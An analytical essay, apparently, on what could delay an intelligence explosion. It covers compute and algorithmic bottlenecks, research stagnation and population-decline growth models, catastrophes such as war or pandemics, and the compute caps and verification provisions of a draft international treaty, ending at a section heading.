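The calendar dates are outdated. Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated from a doubling time of seven months, but Chan and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. A compute slowdown would not delay milestones that AI reaches before it begins. The proportional relationship between compute and the horizon is more useful than the dates. In OpenAI's data, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so if spending stayed flat and chips kept improving by 49 per cent a year, the horizon would double about every 1.7 years. Even with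 that severe slowdown, the horizon would grow about 60-fold in a decade.

The model also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because compute is its only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they assumed that the human staff would grow 1.6-fold a year, and a workforce of AI researchers could grow much faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers had expected more investment in algorithms to partly make up for limits on compute, and automated research to speed up progress once horizons reached tens of hours.

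### Could AI researchers replace missing chips?

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Suppose research effort is 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute) and both inputs start at 1. Doubling labour while compute stays at 1 raises effort from 1 to 1.33. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/labour shrinks towards zero and effort approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so adding labour alone can never more than double effort. The table compares this case with perfect substitutes, where effort is 0.5 × labour + 0.5 × compute.

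| AI labour (compute fixed at 1) | Research effort if complements | Research effort if perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Economists summarise the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. In the example of complements, σ is 0.5.

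Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on this number. They suppose that AI can do everything human researchers do and that the stock of chips is fixed. As before, a and b are the elasticities of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency and research effort. If labour and compute are substitutes, algorithms improve explosively when a + b exceeds 1, which the historical evidence allows. If they are complements, an explosion requires a alone to exceed 1. Discoveries would then have to make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed human workforce could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

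One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute replaces labour, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the estimate is based on how far the firms shifted towards compute in response. The result was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Another version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run near the scale of its largest models, because researchers may have to test ideas at close to full scale. Models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing became cheaper. The firms still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, as one would expect if experiments and labour were complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from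 zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would bias both. Much depends in practice on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

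### Tasks that only people can do

Research could also stall if AI took over most of the work but people had to do the rest. That is why, in Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough. The requirement follows from a ceiling on research. Suppose AI labour becomes so abundant that it no longer limits anything. People can then concentrate on the share of tasks, h, that AI can't do, and research effort can rise to at most

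h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the same staff would achieve without AI,

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, halving h raises the ceiling almost sixfold. For acceleration to continue, h must shrink at more than 1 − σ times the growth rate of research effort. With the central estimates, that means a fall of a little under 30 per cent a year.

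Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli inferred the rate of automation from time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. Better software alone would reduce the share of work that needs people, h, by almost 70 per cent a year. In Tadepalli's simulations, human-only tasks were the sole obstacle to an explosion in 7 per cent of runs, and slow gains in efficiency were the sole obstacle in 37 per cent.

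This uses a task's length to measure its difficulty, so it assumes that an AI able to do week-long tasks can do every shorter one. Some short tasks, such as deciding which research direction deserves a large share of the chips, may be harder to automate than their length suggests. If 5 per cent of the work always needed people, acceleration would eventually end. But the formula would still allow research effort to rise 20-fold if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, and more than 2,000-fold at the central value of σ. An explosion could therefore take AI far past human level before the remaining human work ended it. The formula leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, which could stop the rise well below these limits.

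### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Developers who could not buy more chips would look for better algorithms, but those algorithms might be worth using only with more chips. By an earlier estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for other innovations raised the total reduction to a factor of less than 100.

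Experiments at several scales explained much of the gap. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They conclude that limits on compute, whatever their cause, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that such innovations are hard to recognise in small experiments. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which labour and experiments are complements.

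An extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how a limit on training compute could stop the feedback loop. Let capability be min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. Beyond that point, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency in the threshold condition is zero.

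Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large amounts of compute because they expected to have that much. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated a long way from transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and did not study innovations after 2023.

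### Data, and earlier predictions of a wall

Language models learn first from human writing, and the supply of good public text is limited. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, they estimated that models would use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. They expect better filtering of existing text to give only a one-time boost. Data for later stages of training, such as problems with answers that a program can check, may be easier to expand, and AI could help produce it. Such data would help most in coding and mathematics, and much less where good feedback is slow or expensive.

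Predictions that AI progress will stall have a poor record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had levelled off. By then, developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. One estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates the gain from reasoning training to that from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

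Sutskever may have been right about pre-training, but developers had another method. They are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. But all of this happened while computing power was growing rapidly, so it is weak evidence about what developers could achieve if that growth stopped.

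### How long could a shortage last?

AI research has stalled before. The setbacks of the 1970s and 1980s, known as AI winters, began when results fell short of what researchers had promised. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for Britain's Science Research Council, and the government withdrew most of its support. The American military research agency DARPA also cut its funding, as Congress demanded work with a clearer military use. Funding recovered around 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1981 Japan announced a large computing project, which prompted other governments to spend more.

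Expert systems then proved expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and just as good. Funding recovered gradually in the 1990s as researchers turned to statistical methods. Each winter lasted roughly six to ten years, but some ideas took much longer to succeed. Interest in neural networks fell sharply after 1969, and they did not dominate the field until after 2012, when researchers had enough data and fast enough chips to train large ones.

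The rest of the computer industry kept improving its chips throughout both AI winters, so AI researchers had far better machines when each one ended. Chips might improve less during a new winter, since AI companies now pay for much of the progress in advanced chips. But AI now has hundreds of millions of users and large revenues, and researchers would keep the methods that already work. A crash in investment would probably bankrupt some developers and let others buy their data centres at a discount.

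A lasting shortage would require compute to grow very slowly. The table shows when the world would have ten or a thousand times as much compute as in 2030, at three rates of growth. The fastest is the rate if chips per dollar kept improving as they do now and spending stayed flat.

| Growth of compute after 2030 | Ten times as much | A thousand times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 2036 | 2047 |
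| 10% a year | 2054 | 2102 |
| 3% a year | 2108 | 2264 |

If AI needed a thousand times more compute to cross the threshold, flat spending would delay it by less than two decades at the current rate of chip improvement, 49 per cent a year. The delay would outlast the century only if that rate fell to about 10 per cent or less and better algorithms barely reduced the compute needed. Chips can't keep improving at the current rate for many decades, so such a long delay is possible. Delays of several years are much more plausible, because a fall in investment or a shortage of power or factories could cause one even if hardware and software kept improving. A delay of one or two decades is plausible if labour and compute are strong complements and spending stops growing while AI is still far below the threshold.

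## Could research as a whole stagnate or collapse?

A shortage of chips or money would slow AI while the rest of science carried on, and discoveries in other fields might help end the shortage. If research as a whole stagnated or collapsed, better chips, cheaper energy and new algorithms would all become harder to develop at the same time. That could happen gradually, if discoveries kept getting harder to make and the world ran out of people to make them, or suddenly, through a war or a pandemic.

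Whole regions have stagnated before. The *End Notes* to the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* describe a marked slowdown in the science of the Islamic world that began sometime between 1200 and 1400, though historians disagree about when it came and how deep it was. A small, isolated population can even lose technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually made fewer bone tools until they stopped about 3,500 years ago. These failures were local, whereas research would have to falter almost everywhere to keep the world below the self-improvement threshold.

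### Research is getting less productive

The main evidence for a gradual failure comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2020. They compared the results of research with the effort behind them, using this definition:

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers.

If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 per cent a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. To estimate the effective number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on research by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Less able recruits therefore add less to this number, as long as they earn less.

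| Case | Measure of progress | Average fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | 5.1% a year |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 6.8% a year |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Crop yields | About 5% a year |
| Cancer and heart disease | Falls in mortality | About 5% a year |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labour and machinery can't explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. The chip figure, the eighteenfold fall that Thorstad cites, comes from the research budgets of about 40 chipmakers and equipment suppliers. Industry-wide estimates range from eightfold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research counts as work on chip density. For crops, Bloom and colleagues counted research on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection but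 not on farm machinery. They also found that research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the individual companies they studied, by about 10 per cent a year on average, though the company data are poorer.

American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth rate of total factor productivity has fallen by almost half, so research productivity across the whole economy has fallen 41-fold. New fields have opened as older ones became less productive, as electricity followed steam, but not enough to keep overall research productivity steady. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes a summary in which the researchers say that it halves every 13 years. A country would then have to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

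Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as a proportional improvement, so if the same 100 researchers added one tonne per hectare to crop yields every decade, their measured productivity would fall as yields rose. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that they might more accurately have asked in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the benchmark is reasonable for AI, since developers measure gains in chips and algorithms as multiples.

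None of this amounts to stagnation yet. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the debate, points out that growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find. It continued through the twentieth century because research effort rose by about 4 per cent a year. Stagnation becomes a danger when that effort stops growing. The rise in effort may also explain much of the fall in research productivity, because a larger workforce uses up the easy discoveries sooner, as Bloom and colleagues suggest for chips.

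### What if the number of researchers shrinks?

Economists study that danger with the semi-endogenous growth model, in which growth depends on how fast the research workforce expands. In its simplest form,

flow of new technology = α × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

This equation has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for AI algorithms, with people in place of computing power for experiments. L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ now measures how much adding researchers helps, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

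Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, αL^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so long-run growth must equal λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. Bloom and colleagues' evidence suggests a β of about 3 when λ is 1. If the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by only 0.33 per cent a year in the long run. Sustaining technology growth of 1 per cent would require the workforce to grow by 3 per cent a year, which it can't do for ever if population is flat. A calculation cited in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* attributes 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s to changes that can't continue indefinitely.

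Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if population falls. He makes the simplifying assumption that everyone produces ideas, so the research workforce shrinks at the same rate as the population, η. If technology is growing at rate g when the decline begins, it approaches a ceiling of

(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β) times its starting level.

With λ = 1, β = 3 and both g and η at 1 per cent, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Technology would level off only about 59 per cent above its starting level while the population dwindled. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. The table applies the same equation to different trends in the number of researchers, starting from growth of 1 per cent in 2026.

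| Change in researchers per year | Technology in 2100, compared with 2026 | Growth in 2100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 110% higher | 1% | Grows 1% a year |
| +1% | 62% higher | 0.49% | Grows 0.33% a year |
| None | 48% higher | 0.31% | Growth fades, with no ceiling |
| −1% | 37% higher | 0.19% | Stops 59% higher |

The difference between a shrinking research workforce and a constant one would be fairly small by 2100, though huge in the long run. Most of the slowdown this century would come from the workforce no longer growing. With a constant number of researchers, the world of 2100 would have the technology that steady 1 per cent growth would have brought by about 2065. If the number shrank by 1 per cent a year, it would have the technology that steady growth would have brought by 2057. So if AI advanced in step with technology in general, even a decline that began today would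 prevent an intelligence explosion this century only if the world would otherwise have crossed the threshold for one after about 2057.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on β. If ideas did not get harder to find, technology would level off at 2.7 times its starting level. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, which also fit Bloom and colleagues' data, it would level off at 1.9 times. Jones finds that technology would take 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling, which corresponds to a population decline of 0.5 per cent a year. With a decline of 1 per cent, the same equation gives 49 to 73 years. The ceiling exists only because the population never stops shrinking and only people do research.

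Population decline looks likely but distant. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to hold steady. In the UN's 2019 data, high-income countries averaged 1.7, and China's rate may have dropped to 1.3 in 2020. Because ideas cross borders, Jones thinks the relevant population is that of all idea-producing countries combined, and many of those countries already have low fertility. But population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls, as large younger generations replace small older ones. MacAskill favours a 2020 projection in which world population peaks soon after mid-century and then falls substantially by 2100, with China down to 732 million people. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion, so the world's population would barely have begun to fall by the end of the century.

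Governments could also put a larger share of people into research. Doubling the share would offset 69 years of population decline at 1 per cent a year. The United States spends only about 3 per cent of its output on research and development by the usual measure, and many talented people in poorer countries never get the chance to do research. AI research employs so few people that it could keep growing for a long time while the world's population shrank, if funders still wanted it to.

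### How likely is stagnation this century?

MacAskill thinks stagnation is the most likely of four paths for the world economy before 2100. He gives a 35 per cent chance to growth slowing towards stagnation, 30 per cent to faster growth (perhaps driven by AI), 25 per cent to growth at roughly the rate of the past century, and 10 per cent to a catastrophe that kills billions. He stresses that these numbers are very uncertain.

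MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly steady, which implies that research productivity has fallen at least 500-fold. Each further doubling of technology would need about four times as much research effort as the one before. Bloom and colleagues' β of 3 would imply eight times as much, but MacAskill thinks this may be too pessimistic. The world has met such demands by recruiting so many scientists that most of those who ever lived are probably alive now. He doubts that it can keep doing so as population levels off and then falls.

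The forecaster Eli Lifland, writing on the blog Foxy Scout, puts the chance of stagnation at 5 per cent. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, including Lifland, gave a combined estimate that was also 5 per cent, with individual answers between 1 and 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and MacAskill is about AI. Lifland gives an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive by 2100 if no catastrophe comes first. He infers from MacAskill's other numbers that MacAskill would say about 33 per cent.

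| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | About 33% | 80% |
| Stagnation if there is no such AI | About 52% | 25% |
| Stagnation overall | 35% | 5% |

MacAskill's estimate of the chance of stagnation would fall to about 10 per cent if he accepted only Lifland's view of AI, and to about 17 per cent if he accepted only Lifland's view of a world without transformative AI.

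Lifland also has reasons that don't depend on AI. He suspects that economic statistics miss much of what software and the internet have contributed, especially to the work of the most productive people. He finds it plausible that true productivity growth has risen 5- to 50-fold since 1800, which would make the fall in research productivity much smaller than 500-fold. MacAskill had already argued that the statistics probably missed even more before 1970, when people gained electric light, telephones and running water. I think MacAskill has the stronger argument, since a 50-fold rise in growth would be hard to overlook.

 

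England's measured productivity growth in the early nineteenth century was about 1.7 per cent a year, so even a fivefold rise would mean true growth of more than 8 per cent a year today.

Lifland's point about new fields is harder to dismiss. Returns may diminish within an established approach and then recover when a new one opens up, as happened in deep learning after the language model GPT-3. He also expects some countries would respond to stagnation with human cloning or genetic enhancement, despite current taboos, because producing more gifted researchers might make a country a world power.

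MacAskill's 35 per cent includes futures in which economies merely slow and AI might still advance, so it is not the probability that stagnation will prevent an intelligence explosion. It also partly reflects his doubts about AI, since he assumes that a world with human-level AI would not be stagnating. In some of his stagnant futures, AI fails to arrive because research in general has slowed, but in others research slows because AI proved too hard, so the stagnation is a result of AI's failure rather than its cause. Both men made their estimates in 2022, before AI did a substantial share of the work at AI companies.

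### Could AI researchers arrive before the decline?

L in Jones's equation is a number of people, but it could include anything that produces ideas. Suppose that in 2026 people do 100 units of research and AI does 1. The number of people then shrinks by 1 per cent a year, while AI's contribution doubles every three years. By 2046, people would do 82 units and AI about 102. That total is about what it would be if research effort had grown by 3 per cent a year, the rate needed for steady 1 per cent growth. If AI's contribution doubled only every ten years, total effort would fall by about a fifth by the early 2060s and regain its 2026 level around 2080.

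On present trends, AI is likely to automate research well before population decline slows it noticeably. That slowdown would take decades, whereas Anthropic reports that AI already does about a quarter of the company's AI research with only high-level human supervision. Research could still stagnate first if AI stopped improving soon, at a level where it helps researchers but can't replace them.

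The calculation above treats AI and people as interchangeable. If some essential tasks always needed people, technology would again have a ceiling, though a higher one. Suppose that AI took over 90 per cent of research tasks and then improved no further, and that people moved to the remaining tenth. If no task could substitute for another, research effort would rise at most tenfold and then shrink with the population. With the same values as before, technology would level off at the cube root of 31, or about 3.1 times its starting level, instead of 1.6 times. No one knows whether that would be enough to cross the threshold.

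If stagnation set in, it might last a long time. Jones shows that a society that waited too long could remain trapped even if it then adopted the best possible population policy. MacAskill thinks stagnation could last for over a thousand years in expectation, partly because a single global culture might turn against technology. Lifland expects about 600 years, and argues that a few cultures with high fertility would eventually make up most of the population and restart growth. Both estimates far exceed the 74 years left in this century, so whether stagnation would prevent an intelligence explosion this century depends on whether it begins early enough.

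### A war over Taiwan

A sudden disaster could disrupt research sooner than population decline would. A war over Taiwan could destroy the island's chip factories, cut off their supplies or scatter the engineers who run them. It would not destroy the chips already working in data centres elsewhere, or the published research on how to use them. AI companies would have to work with a nearly fixed stock of chips, which would gradually wear out.

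TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That took more than four years in peacetime, with help from experienced staff in Taiwan. Replacing most of Taiwan's chip output without that help would take longer, perhaps five to ten years, although Samsung and Intel could expand production in the meantime. Governments that had just fought over chips would also have strong reasons to pay for new factories.

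By itself, such a war would delay an intelligence explosion. It would prevent one this century only if the world would otherwise have crossed the threshold in the 2090s, or if the fighting grew into something much worse. Escalation is a real possibility. MacAskill cites research in which wars accompanied up to half of past shifts in power between a dominant country and its rival, though some scholars expect future shifts to be less dangerous.

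### Nuclear war

A nuclear war would destroy cities, and with them many of the universities, laboratories, power stations and data centres on which AI research depends. MacAskill cites an estimate that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people. Other estimates of the deaths from a Russian attack on the United States alone range from tens to hundreds of millions. Smoke from burning cities might also cool the planet and ruin harvests, but climate scientists disagree about how severe these effects would be.

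Societies have recovered quickly from terrible destruction. Hiroshima had between 255,000 and 343,000 inhabitants before the atomic bomb fell in 1945, and 357,000 by 1955. But the rest of Japan, and later American aid and trade, helped it rebuild. After an all-out war, the countries best able to help would be in ruins too. Advanced chips need equipment and materials from many countries, so their production might take much longer to recover than a city's population.

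The length of the delay would depend on how far technology fell. If the surviving countries kept modern industry, a delay of a few decades seems plausible, though nobody has good evidence for a precise figure. A fall to preindustrial technology would almost certainly prevent an explosion this century. The world took more than two centuries to advance from the technology of 1800 to today's. Even if survivors with books and ruins to learn from did it three times as fast, they would need about 75 years.

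MacAskill puts the chance of a fall that deep this century, from any cause, at about 1 per cent. He is at least 95 per cent confident that civilisation would recover, though his confidence drops to somewhat less than 90 per cent if people had already burned the easily accessible fossil fuels. Coal near the surface still holds about as much energy as the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980, so survivors could industrialise again. In the long run, even a collapse would probably only delay an intelligence explosion.

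### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic would kill researchers but leave their buildings, chips and records intact. Covid-19 had caused about 17 million excess deaths by November 2021, and the world economy shrank in 2020. AI continued to advance anyway. An engineered disease could be far deadlier. In November 2021, forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus implied a 0.6 per cent chance that one would kill at least 95 per cent of humanity by 2100.

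Suppose that a pandemic in 2030 killed half of all AI researchers, that progress ran at half speed from then on, and that the threshold had been ten years away. The world would cross it in 2050 instead of 2040. The crossing would slip past 2100 only if progress stayed below a seventh of its former pace, which would mean losing more than 85 per cent of researchers without replacing them. The delay could be longer than this, because a chip industry that lost half its specialists might stop working altogether. It could also be shorter, since AI systems could take over some of the work.

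European wages more than doubled in the century after the Black Death, and some economic historians think the plague sped up later growth because scarce labour encouraged investment and invention. In Jones's model, by contrast, fewer people always means fewer ideas. A modern research economy depends on far more specialists than a medieval one did, so the medieval recovery is weak evidence about how quickly AI research would revive.

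### Would disaster strike in time?

A disaster can hold back an intelligence explosion only if it strikes before the world crosses the threshold. MacAskill's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills billions covers the whole period to 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the chance is about 1 per cent by 2035 and about 3 per cent by 2050. The risk may well be higher in some decades than in others, but the earlier the threshold would otherwise be crossed, the less likely a disaster is to happen before then.

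Several disasters in succession could prevent an intelligence explosion this century rather than just delay it. Lifland considers repeated catastrophes the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation. One collapse would also be evidence that civilisation is more fragile than it seemed. MacAskill illustrates this with someone who sees a 90 per cent probability that the chance of collapse in a century is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent probability that it is 40 per cent. That person should initially put the overall chance at about 5 per cent, but should raise it to about 33 per cent after one collapse and recovery.

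## How would a deliberate ban work, and how long could it hold?

Governments could try to hold back an intelligence explosion by banning the work that leads to one, but the ban would have to cover every capable developer in every country. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on each. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numerical limits. Scher and colleagues republished the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026 and still thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They also warned that advances in AI could weaken it,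 and that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it.

### What the treaty would cap

The treaty would limit the training compute that a developer may use on one model.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

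The treaty measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A cluster of 16 could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap is less than a tenth of what each of them used. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms will achieve more with each operation.

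People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the cap allows. Officials could also exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. In the monitored band, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, which would stop them from using algorithms discovered illegally. Inspectors would see the code and data before a run and could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities.

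### Why chips are the point of control

Governments can count chips much more easily than copies of a program. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. The developer of a dangerous model might have no way to prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Chips are expensive physical objects, and their supply depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC, these include Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

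Training is also easier to monitor than use. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A ban on training can therefore focus on large data centres, as long as nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous to run.

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The limit of 16 is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

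Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, is more optimistic, arguing in *Persuasion* that satellites can easily track AI data centres because they use as much power as small cities. The largest sites today do use that much, but a secret project might be much smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, on the grounds that rogue data centres would be hard to detect. Tracking would work best if it began before anyone had a reason to hide chips.

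### Who would inspect, and what would happen to violators

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body would run inspections and update the rules. Its director could lower the compute cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join later, and only members could buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues think a global ban is necessary because partial ones would gain little time. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

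A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection. If the council approved it by consensus, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. As drafted, this rule would let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has ever requested one. The two governments would still have their own intelligence agencies, and the treaty would offer whistleblowers anonymity and asylum.

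National laws would punish individuals who broke the rules. A country that broke them could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips, and sanctions. As a last resort, member countries could sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that had never signed the agreement. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce that clause against the United States or China.

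### Why a compute cap alone erodes

A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithmic efficiency rises. The same progress also shows up, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, in more capable models for the same compute. Developers who obeyed the cap would therefore build better models every year, and sooner or later a dangerous capability would need no more compute than the cap allowed. If it needs R times the permitted compute today, and algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by g each year, that will happen after

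ln R / ln g years.

| Compute needed, as a multiple of the cap | Efficiency triples yearly | Grows 1.5-fold | Grows 1.2-fold | Growth at which the cap lasts 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 6 years | 13 years | 3% a year |
| 100 | 4 years | 11 years | 25 years | 6% a year |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 23 years | 51 years | 13% a year |
| 1,000,000 | 13 years | 34 years | 76 years | 21% a year |

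Nobody knows which row is right, but it makes little difference if progress continues at its current pace of threefold a year. Even if a dangerous capability needed a million times the permitted compute, a cap set in 2026 would stop working before 2040. Progress may also be faster. Barnett cites estimates between threefold and 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold a hundredfold margin would be gone in just over a year.

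Governments could keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a separate proposal for pausing AI development, would let regulators revise compute thresholds quickly for this reason. But governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If the limit of 16 H100s fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years. An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit would reach home computers about one or two years later. Scher and colleagues are not sure that governments could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to do so.

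Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, for example by letting it work longer on each problem. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". MIRI's draft partly addresses her objection by separately limiting further training of old models, but it sets no similar limit on how long people may run them.

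The erosion might slow under a ban, because researchers need chips for their experiments and some of the most valuable algorithms pay off only at large scale. In an earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett concluded that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. Scher reports the paper's finding that about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with less than the power of eight H100s. The treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored.

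### The case for restricting research

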